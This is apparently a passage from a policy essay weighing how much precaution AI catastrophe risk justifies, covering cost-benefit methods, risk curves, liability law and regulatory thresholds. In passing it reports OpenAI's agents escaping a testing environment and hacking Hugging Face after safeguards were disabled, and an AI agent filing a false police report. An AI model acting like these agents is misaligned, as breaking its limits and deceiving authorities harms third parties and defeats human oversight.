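The third premise of the argument is that costly precautions can be worth paying for even when the disaster they guard against is unlikely. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI helps to cause a disaster that kills a million people. These figures are invented, but they aren't unreasonable compared with the 0.2 to 0.3 percent chance that forecasters gave to a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. In 999 years out of 1,000, no disaster happens, and whoever paid for precautions appears to have wasted the money.

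Nobody has settled how much precaution a small chance of catastrophe justifies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists deciding which risks to accept as one of the stages of risk management that still has unresolved problems. Regulators faced the same question over chemical plants and floods long before AI, and the rules that they and economists devised imply very different amounts of precaution in the million-death case.

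### Expected value and break-even

The simplest rule, expected value, is to spend no more on a precaution than the expected harm it prevents. In this case the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. To compare this with the cost of a precaution, American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. Economists derive such figures from what people pay, or say they would pay, to reduce small risks to themselves, and from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

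The expected harm is then $10 billion a year. A measure that cuts the risk by a tenth would prevent 100 expected deaths a year, so it is worth up to $1 billion a year. It would be easily justified at $300 million, but at $3 billion it would cost $30 million for each death prevented, and spending that money on road safety or hospitals could probably save more people.

Break-even analysis runs the calculation backwards, which helps when people disagree about the probability. It finds the lowest probability at which a measure is worth its cost:

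break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × value of the harm)

If a catastrophe would kill a million people and each death is valued at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion. A measure that costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk breaks even if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. An equally effective measure that costs $100 million a year breaks even at 0.01 percent. Two people who put the yearly chance at 0.05 percent and 2 percent can therefore agree that the cheaper measure is justified, though they will disagree about the more expensive one.

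In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends this method when experts can give a range for the benefits but can't say which part of the range is most likely. A rule that costs $100 million should go ahead if its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. In the million-death case, suppose the yearly chance is somewhere between 0.01 and 1 percent. Reducing that chance by a tenth is then worth between $100 million and $10 billion a year. A regulator can approve a $50 million measure and reject a $20 billion one on the basis of this range, but would need to know more to decide whether to spend $1 billion.

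### Two economic estimates for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the value of a life to consider how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year. Jones also notes that Americans, facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent from COVID-19, limited their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP, though he doesn't suggest that this was the right amount to give up.

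How much to spend depends on what the spending achieves. Jones's baseline assumes that:

- AI poses a one-time 1 percent risk of killing everyone, which comes due after ten years.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At the current size of the American economy, that is nearly $5 trillion a year.

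Jones considers the inputs very uncertain and ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, which is over $310 billion a year.

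The best amount to spend changes abruptly with the size of the risk, which the average does not show. With a risk of 0.1 percent and the other baseline values unchanged, the best amount is nothing. Solving Jones's equations for other risks shows that spending becomes worthwhile above about 0.24 percent. Under these equations, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP if all of that risk fell within the next ten years, but nothing if it were spread evenly over the rest of the century.

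Spending drops to zero because the model assumes that safety is very expensive. In the baseline, $310 billion removes only about a third of one percent of the risk. The million-death disaster also has roughly a 1 percent chance within ten years, but it would kill only one person in 8,000, so Jones's formula gives zero spending for it too. Yet a measure that removed a tenth of that risk for $300 million a year would easily pass the break-even test. The results differ because the formula and the test use different assumptions about how much risk a given amount of money can remove.

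Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from a list of measures. They are responding to longtermists, people who give great weight to how the far future goes, and they argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. Their package for the United States would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war and research on AI safety. They assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, and then calculate its value:

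1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five out of every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

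The package passes comfortably even though several of the inputs are cautious. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs, even counting only Americans. In the million-death case, if the deaths were spread evenly over the world, only about 40,000 would be American, and a US government that counted only Americans would pay at most $40 million a year for the measure worth $1 billion to the world. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost of measures that are too expensive for any one of them.

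The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in catastrophe risk is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defence would need more space. The package would still break even if the reduction were only about 0.06 points. But at most $10 billion of the money is for AI, and that portion would fund research, so even a complete defence of the package would not show that developers should have new duties.

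#### Whether the measure works

One objection to both estimates is that the size of a harm is not evidence that a particular measure would reduce it. Jones assumes a relationship between spending and safety, and Shulman and Thornley rely on their judgement. A campaigner can make a similar assumption by describing a terrible pandemic and then demanding an audit rule without evidence that audits would reduce the risk.

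The objection is correct. However terrible the disaster, somebody still has to estimate the effect of the rule. In the million-death case, an expected-value calculation shows that a duty costing the industry $200 million a year is worthwhile only if it removes at least 2 percent of the risk. If it removes 0.1 percent, it is worth $10 million a year. If it pushes dangerous work towards less careful developers, it could do more harm than good.

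Such estimates exist for some measures. In one scenario in the 2025 biosecurity survey, the experts' forecasts implied that model safeguards and DNA screening together would remove 68 percent of the risk of a large epidemic. A measure that cut the million-death risk by the same proportion would be worth up to $6.8 billion a year. The 68 percent figure is a forecast by people who had never seen the measures in use, but it is relevant evidence because it estimates how much risk they would remove.

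### Societal risk curves

Expected value treats a one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths as equal to 1,000 deaths every year. Many people think one enormous disaster is worse, and some safety regulators agree. They limit what they call societal risk, the yearly chance of an accident that kills a given number of people or more. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives the general form of the limit:

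yearly chance of N or more deaths ≤ C / N^a

C is the highest acceptable chance of an accident with at least one death. The exponent a sets how quickly the acceptable chance falls as accidents get bigger. If a is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely, and engineers call this limit risk neutral. If a is 2, that accident must be 100 times less likely. The usual justification for the steeper limit is that the public is especially averse to accidents with many victims.

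The Netherlands uses a C of one in 1,000 and an a of 2 for each hazardous installation. According to *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, by Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, the country devised the rule for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later extended it to major chemical sites.

| Deaths | Highest acceptable yearly chance if a = 1 | Highest acceptable yearly chance if a = 2 |
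|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in a quadrillion (10^-15) |

The million-death case exceeds the Dutch limit by a factor of a trillion. No developer could show that it met the limit. An event with a yearly chance of 10^-15 would happen about once in 70,000 times the age of the universe, so a clean safety record would have to last for quadrillions of years to prove compliance. Calculation wouldn't help either, because the analysts would have to be almost perfectly certain that they had overlooked nothing. Jonkman and colleagues report that even for ordinary chemical plants, risk estimates can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineer. The Dutch government responded by requiring everyone to use the same model, which makes the estimates consistent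 but not necessarily right.

The Dutch rule for filling stations was never meant for disasters of this size, and the Dutch live with risks far above its limit. In 2010, Jonkman and colleagues estimated that the flood-prone area called Zuid-Holland had a 1-in-10,000 chance of flooding each year, with about 1,566 expected deaths if it flooded. By the measure used for industrial sites, its risk was about 100,000 times the limit. The authorities may also permit a plant that exceeds the limit if they give reasons.

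The curves are more useful as a test of consistency. Anyone who accepts a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a million deaths, and who is neutral about accident size, should also accept an industry certain to have one accident every year that kills 1,000 people. With the steeper curve, the equivalent is a yearly accident that kills about 31,600 people. Few people would tolerate either unless the industry brought enormous benefits.

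Dutch policy also limits the risk to each individual, and the same case looks safe by that standard. Averaged over the world's population, each person's chance of dying in the disaster is about one in eight million a year, which is below the Dutch limit of one in a million for people who live near a hazardous plant. A company could truthfully tell each customer that their risk was negligible, even though a government had good reason to find the total risk unacceptable.

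The choice of the exponent a is hard to defend with evidence. One argument for the steeper curve is that a million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals, food supplies and governments, causing many more deaths. But if an analyst can estimate those deaths, they belong in N, and a higher exponent would count them twice.

### Fat tails

The same formula can describe both how likely disasters are and how likely they are allowed to be. The example so far has assumed that the disaster kills exactly a million people, but a virus or cyberattack capable of that might kill ten million or a hundred million. If the probability falls only slowly as the harm grows, statisticians call the distribution fat-tailed.

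Suppose the yearly chance of at least a million deaths is still 0.1 percent, but the disaster could kill any number of people up to the world population of 8.2 billion. Each time the number of deaths doubles, the chance of at least that many deaths falls by a factor of 2^b.

| How fast the probability falls | Yearly chance of 100 million or more deaths | Expected deaths a year | Value at $10 million per life |
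|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly a million deaths | None | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| b = 2 | 1 in 10 million | 2,000 | $20 billion |
| b = 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| b = 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 180,000 | $1.8 trillion |

The chance of a disaster with a million or more victims is the same in all four rows, but the expected harm in the last row is 180 times that in the first. Half of the expected deaths in the last row come from the possibility that everybody dies. If there were no limit to the number of victims, the expected harm in the last two rows would be infinite.

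In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of catastrophic climate change can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Scientists have too few observations to rule out extreme warming, so the probability they assign to it falls slowly as the warming gets more severe. In Weitzman's model, the loss of welfare also grows without limit as people approach destitution. Weighting the losses by their probabilities gives an infinite expected loss, which would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Weitzman concluded that the result of an analysis can depend mainly on where the analyst stops counting extreme outcomes, which is often an arbitrary choice. He did not recommend infinite spending. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result needs special assumptions about both the probability of extreme outcomes and the value people place on avoiding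 disaster.

For AI too, a single figure for a typical disaster probably understates the expected harm, since it leaves out everything worse. But there is no record of AI disasters from which to estimate b, so someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing a suitable value. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) accepts that fat tails can be a reason to eliminate the worst outcomes, but he finds the decision much harder when doing so would also eliminate very large gains.

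#### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about where expected-value reasoning can lead. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives in return. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if you give the promise even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If you still refuse, the stranger can promise to save more. Critics worry that warnings about AI work the same way, and that tiny probabilities of vast harms would come to dominate every decision.

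The million-death case is not a Pascal's mugging, because it depends on neither a minuscule probability nor an astronomical number of victims. Its chance of one in 1,000 a year is ten times that of the great fire in the apartment building example, and people routinely insure themselves against events as unlikely as that.

Counting only the harm to people alive today also removes much of the problem. At $10 million each, the lives of everyone on Earth are worth about $82 quadrillion. A one-in-a-trillion yearly chance of killing everyone would then justify spending only $82,000 a year, too little to dominate the decision. But at one in a million, the figure is $82 billion, eight times the expected harm of the million-death disaster. Extinction can therefore still outweigh smaller disasters at probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably.

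The objection is strongest when people count the value of all the generations that might otherwise live. Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots", because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Jones counts the future without going to extremes in one version of the model, which gives weight to one future population as large as today's. This raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

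Whether a very small probability justifies a precaution also depends on the evidence for it. If the only reason to take a one-in-a-billion danger seriously is that nobody can rule it out, the same reason applies to a one-in-a-billion chance that the precaution itself causes the disaster, and the two may cancel out. For AI, however, laboratory trials, security tests and the escape of OpenAI's agents provide evidence about particular steps towards a disaster, and there is no matching evidence that testing a model makes a pandemic more likely.

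### When nobody can give a probability

Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act even when the probability of harm is unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that they point to cases in which officials disregarded early warnings and allowed avoidable damage. In its strong form, the principle requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the potential risk.

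Sunstein (2003) argued against the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Precautions have risks of their own, so applying the principle consistently would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all", as Sunstein wrote in *The Paralyzing Principle*. For example, a regulator who blocks an AI model because it might help design a virus may also block a tool that would have helped design the vaccine.

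A narrower version of the precautionary principle applies only to catastrophes. Sunstein (2006) defends it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, partly on the grounds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Those are reasons to take expected value more seriously, and the principle goes beyond expected value only under Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

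One rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes in the 2024 article, gives the example of a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. The first ends with either $100 or being shot, and the second with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. It seems sensible to take the second.

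Maximin is a bad rule for the million-death case because it ignores the 0.1 percent chance and would give the same answer if the chance were one in a billion. It would forbid AI even if AI were certain to save 100,000 lives a year. The rule is more plausible if nobody can estimate the chance. Gardiner adopts three conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is one that people can hardly accept, and they care little about what they give up by being cautious. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible.

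A modest testing requirement might meet all of these conditions. A ban on advanced AI would not, because people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that advanced AI might bring. Sunstein therefore worries that the rule is trivial, since everyone already agrees on removing a possible catastrophe when it means giving up almost nothing, and the real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices. Past uses of the rule also give reason for caution, because its advocates applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that Sunstein says now look badly out of date.

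Sunstein suggests asking two questions that can be answered without a probability: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by ruling it out. A safeguard that could prevent the million-death disaster for $1 billion a year would cost a ten-thousandth of the loss each year, and a cautious government might buy it without knowing the odds. Giving up AI altogether could cost trillions of dollars a year, so the comparison would no longer clearly favour caution.

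Complete ignorance is also rare, as Sunstein acknowledges. Even the middle half of the forecasts for a large outbreak in 2028 spanned a factor of 200, but a break-even analysis can still use a range that wide to show that some cheap measures are justified and some expensive ones are not.

### The victims of delay

Precautions can also kill people by delaying something that would have saved them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

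The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

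This figure depends almost entirely on the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added 20 years to the average life, the same formula would put the limit at 33 percent, and if it added one year, at 2.4 percent. The model also includes only people alive now, and it treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40, though many people would refuse a gamble with a 90 percent chance of immediate death, whatever the prize.

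Bostrom then relaxes several of these assumptions. Waiting can be worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk over time, and more so if people value a life less than in proportion to its length. Although Bostrom makes a strong case for speed, in many versions of his model the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Researchers can learn most about safety during that pause, because they have the actual system to study. The pause is longer when the initial risk is very high.

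*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew sharp criticism. A commenter in an online discussion said its calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" because it assumed away most of the moral and practical problems. A reply defended the calculation as one component of a more plausible view. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

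The comparison with never building superintelligence also makes speed look better than it should, because medicine would keep improving without superintelligence. A similar problem affects Jones's earlier work, which found that people might accept fairly large risks from AI if it also reduced mortality. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended that work to allow for economic growth from other sources, which weakened the case for accepting high risks.

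Delaying AI can still lead to many deaths in the million-death case, which does not require anyone to live for 1,400 years. Suppose AI would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, a tiny share of the 62 million that occur annually. A one-year delay would then lead to 10,000 more deaths. If the extra year of safety work cut the risk by a tenth, it would save 100 expected lives a year afterwards, so offsetting those deaths would take a century. With the fat tail in which b is 1, it would take ten years. A shorter delay would lead to fewer deaths, but it would offset them sooner only if the earliest safety work reduced the risk most. If researchers could achieve the whole cut in one month, for example, the delay would lead to about 830 deaths and offset them in roughly eight years, or in ten months with the fat tail.

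A pause may also fail to improve safety, in which case people would have died waiting without any benefit. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or move the work to less scrupulous developers. Computer hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly and dangerously once it ended.

The harm from delay counts most against long pauses and bans. Reporting accidents and protecting a model's weights from theft need not delay anyone's treatment. Under the same assumptions as before, two weeks of testing before a release would lead to about 380 additional deaths, and only if no model already on the market could do the same work.

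## Why the duty would fall on developers before any harm

A developer that tests for two weeks before a release is taking a precaution before any harm occurs. A government could instead let companies release what they like and make them pay for any damage afterwards, which is how the law treats many products. Anyone defending the fourth premise has to show why payment afterwards would not be enough, and why developers should take the precautions when banks, hospitals and DNA suppliers could also protect themselves and the public.

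### Liability and regulation

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, a company chooses its own precautions, knowing that it may have to compensate anyone it harms. Under regulation, a public authority requires certain precautions whether or not harm ever follows. Shavell identified four considerations that decide which works better:

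1. If the company understands the risk better than the regulator does, liability has the advantage, because the company picks the precautions.
2. If the harm could exceed what the company owns, regulation has the advantage.
3. If victims often can't sue successfully, regulation again has the advantage.
4. Liability tends to be cheaper to run, because courts have work only after an accident, while inspectors have to check everyone.

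AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, and a rule written this year may require a test that is pointless next year. This is a serious point in favour of liability. But the second consideration favours regulation more strongly as the possible harm grows.

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. A court can't collect more than the company owns, so the company's expected payout is only 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Suppose also that a safeguard costs $3 billion and halves the chance of disaster. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth its cost. But it saves the company only $500 million in expected payouts, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it.

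The general formula is

expected payout = p × s × min(H, A)

where p is the chance of the harm, s is the chance that the victims sue and win, H is the size of the harm and A is the company's assets. If the harm were $50 billion and the victims were sure to win, the company would bear all of it, and its interests would match the public's. Above $100 billion, further harm costs the company nothing. A $10 trillion disaster would not add a cent to its expected payout.

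The real gap could be wider, because much of an AI company's market value reflects hopes of future profit, and that value might vanish the day after a disaster, leaving less for the victims. It could also be narrower, because executives have reputations to protect and face the same dangers as everyone else, so many would spend more on safety than the formula predicts.

Liability is even weaker when the harm is irreversible, because compensation can replace a server but not a person. Courts still award damages for ordinary deaths, partly because the threat of paying makes companies careful. That threat is weakest for the disasters that would kill the most people, and it disappears for one that would kill everyone, because there could be no lawsuit.

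Victims may also be unable to trace the cause. If a group releases a pathogen after consulting three companies' chatbots, several textbooks and an open model on its own computer, investigators may never recover the conversations. Even if they do, each developer can say that its model wasn't needed for the attack and that the attackers are responsible for the crime. Kierans and colleagues explain that a nuclear operator, by contrast, remains liable for harm that third parties cause if it failed to provide adequate security, and they want AI companies to have a similar responsibility. Such a rule would help victims who know which model the attackers used.

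Under liability law, a company can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless, a strength that critics of liability can overlook. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court could reason the same way about the $3 billion safeguard, but only after the disaster, and it still couldn't collect more than $100 billion.

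Shavell concluded that society should generally use both liability and prior rules. The argument from magnitude requires prior rules only where the harm could be too large to pay for or too hard to trace, so courts can still handle ordinary accidents.

### Charging for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes changing liability law instead of supplementing it with detailed rules. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepts that no court could collect damages for the worst disasters, which are too large for anyone to insure. He proposes that courts collect earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then owe punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it took, on top of compensation for the actual harm.

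In the example, the company avoids paying for $9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same model also has a 20 percent chance of a near miss. If a court adds $45 billion to the bill for a near miss, the company's expected payments rise by $9 billion, enough to cover the shortfall. If the chance of a near miss is only 5 percent, the court would have to add $180 billion, which the company doesn't have. With these figures, the method covers the full shortfall only if near misses are at least nine times as likely as catastrophes, and it would do nothing about a disaster that came without warning.

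The company must also have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If it could prevent the small accident with a patch that left that risk unchanged, the penalty would do little to improve safety. Weil therefore wants higher damages when the measures that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

American law makes such awards difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, although judges may also consider the harm that was likely to result. A jury would also need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and a tenfold error in that estimate would make the penalty roughly ten times too large or too small. A company facing a $45 billion bill for a near miss would be strongly tempted to hide it. Weil's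 proposal would therefore probably need a legal duty to report near misses, which is itself a rule that applies before the catastrophe.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. If the developer in the example had to buy $800 billion of cover, a fair premium would be 1 percent of that, or $8 billion. The $3 billion safeguard would cut the premium to $4 billion, so the company would save more than the safeguard costs. This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard is in place and that it helps. Insurers would therefore want to inspect models before covering them, and would in effect become private regulators.

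If developers had to insure against AI catastrophes, probably no one would sell them a policy. A fire insurer can pay its claims because houses mostly burn at different times, whereas one flawed model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on. If they refused cover, compulsory insurance would become a ban on frontier models, and legislators would have left that decision to insurers.

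The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Kierans and colleagues describe the act as capping liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country contributes. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost Japan roughly ten times as much.

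The shared layer gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which would be useful among AI companies too. The cap, however, weakens an operator's incentive to improve its own safety. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap gets victims paid quickly but does not limit the risk itself. They suggest offering AI companies a similar cap in exchange for federal certification of their safety practices. If the developer in the example had its liability capped at $50 billion, its expected payout would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so certification would have to make up for the weaker deterrent from lawsuits.

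Price-Anderson is a weak precedent for relying on liability alone, because an American reactor operator also needs a federal licence before starting a reactor, and federal inspectors visit afterwards. Price-Anderson's insurance scheme supplements those rules, much as Shavell recommended.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

California courts may now decide whether a developer is responsible for what its agents do. On September 29, 2026, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the July attack. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), this appears to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's anti-hacking law and claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money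 to deal with the attack. Hugging Face is not a party, and LASST wants a court order rather than damages.

The California law AB 316 helps LASST because it prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The harder issue may be what OpenAI's staff knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, so LASST will probably have to rely on earlier decisions, such as disabling the cyber safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

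California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", on the ground that OpenAI knew the models it tested were dangerous but ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta argues that this made the company a public nuisance and that OpenAI misled people about its testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if the court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers.

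OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". In reply to California, the company said the state was singling it out over a problem at "every major AI lab", as *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports. That is a weak defence under the reasoning of the tugboat case, but a fair argument for rules that cover everyone. OpenAI also told the Associated Press that it wanted to advance "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

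In another suit, filed on November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one of the companies, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

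No ruling has been reported in any of the three cases, so the courts have yet to settle who is responsible. Even a win for the plaintiffs would not show that liability can handle a catastrophe, because the damage in July was small enough for OpenAI to pay for. All three sets of plaintiffs are asking for court orders that would change how companies behave in future, so they are using liability law to get something close to regulation. The cases also give some evidence that harm is hard to trace, even after an attack as well documented as this one. According to the state, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoena with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

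### Choosing which developers to bind

A regulator who acts before any harm has happened can't select developers by who caused it, so the law needs another way to decide which developers have the duty. Lawmakers have mainly chosen them by the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue and the number of users.

| Measure | Example | When officials can know it | What it tracks best | What it can miss |
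|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California | Before or during training | General capability | Efficient or specialised models |
| Revenue | More than $500 million a year in California | After the previous year ends | Ability to afford the duties | Well-funded developers with few sales |
| Users | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | After release | Breadth of everyday harm | Models in internal use |

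Training compute is a useful measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. It also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so a law based only on the number of customers of a released product would not have covered them.

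But a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a different level of danger every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a developer could then produce it without reaching California's threshold. Meanwhile, the EU's lower threshold may cover models that have become ordinary. Specialised biology models also need much less compute than general ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set their threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

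All developers covered by California's compute threshold have some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must publish and follow a full safety framework. This spares small firms an expense that might ruin them, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that has raised $10 billion from investors and sold nothing can train the same model as a company with $50 billion in sales. Shavell's analysis suggests a reason to watch small firms more closely, because a company with $1 billion in assets has only a hundredth as much to lose in court as the $100 billion company in the example.

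User numbers help estimate harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but are of little use for estimating the risk of rare attacks. A lone attacker will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, even if it has few customers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends choosing a threshold to suit the purpose of each duty, with a way to update the number or replace the measure. By that standard, one threshold should not trigger every duty. Compute is a sensible trigger for protecting a model during training, while the number of users is a better trigger for reporting harms from everyday use. For expensive duties, such as outside audits, a dangerous test result would be a more direct reason than any of the three measures, though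 officials would first need a rule about which models to test.

### The case for defences elsewhere

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who consider extinction estimates too unreliable for policy, would put most of the effort elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They argue that a model's abilities have no effect on the world until companies build products from them and organisations change how they work. That takes time, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators already demand evidence, so institutions have a chance to adapt.

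Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models refuse harmful requests. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, because the difference lies in what the person does with the text. An email provider that scans messages for suspicious links and senders has much better information. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker has to act.

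"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that because nobody knows how AI will develop, policy should favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand many kinds of trouble. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. The paper considers such limits hard to enforce and warns that they concentrate power. They may also leave society fragile, because if the trusted companies fail once, nobody else has built defences.

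The events of 2026 give this view some support. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks that Britain's cyber security centre reported. Duties on a few leading companies also may not reach the cheap open models that some attackers used. Even in July, a downstream defender noticed the attack first. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch.

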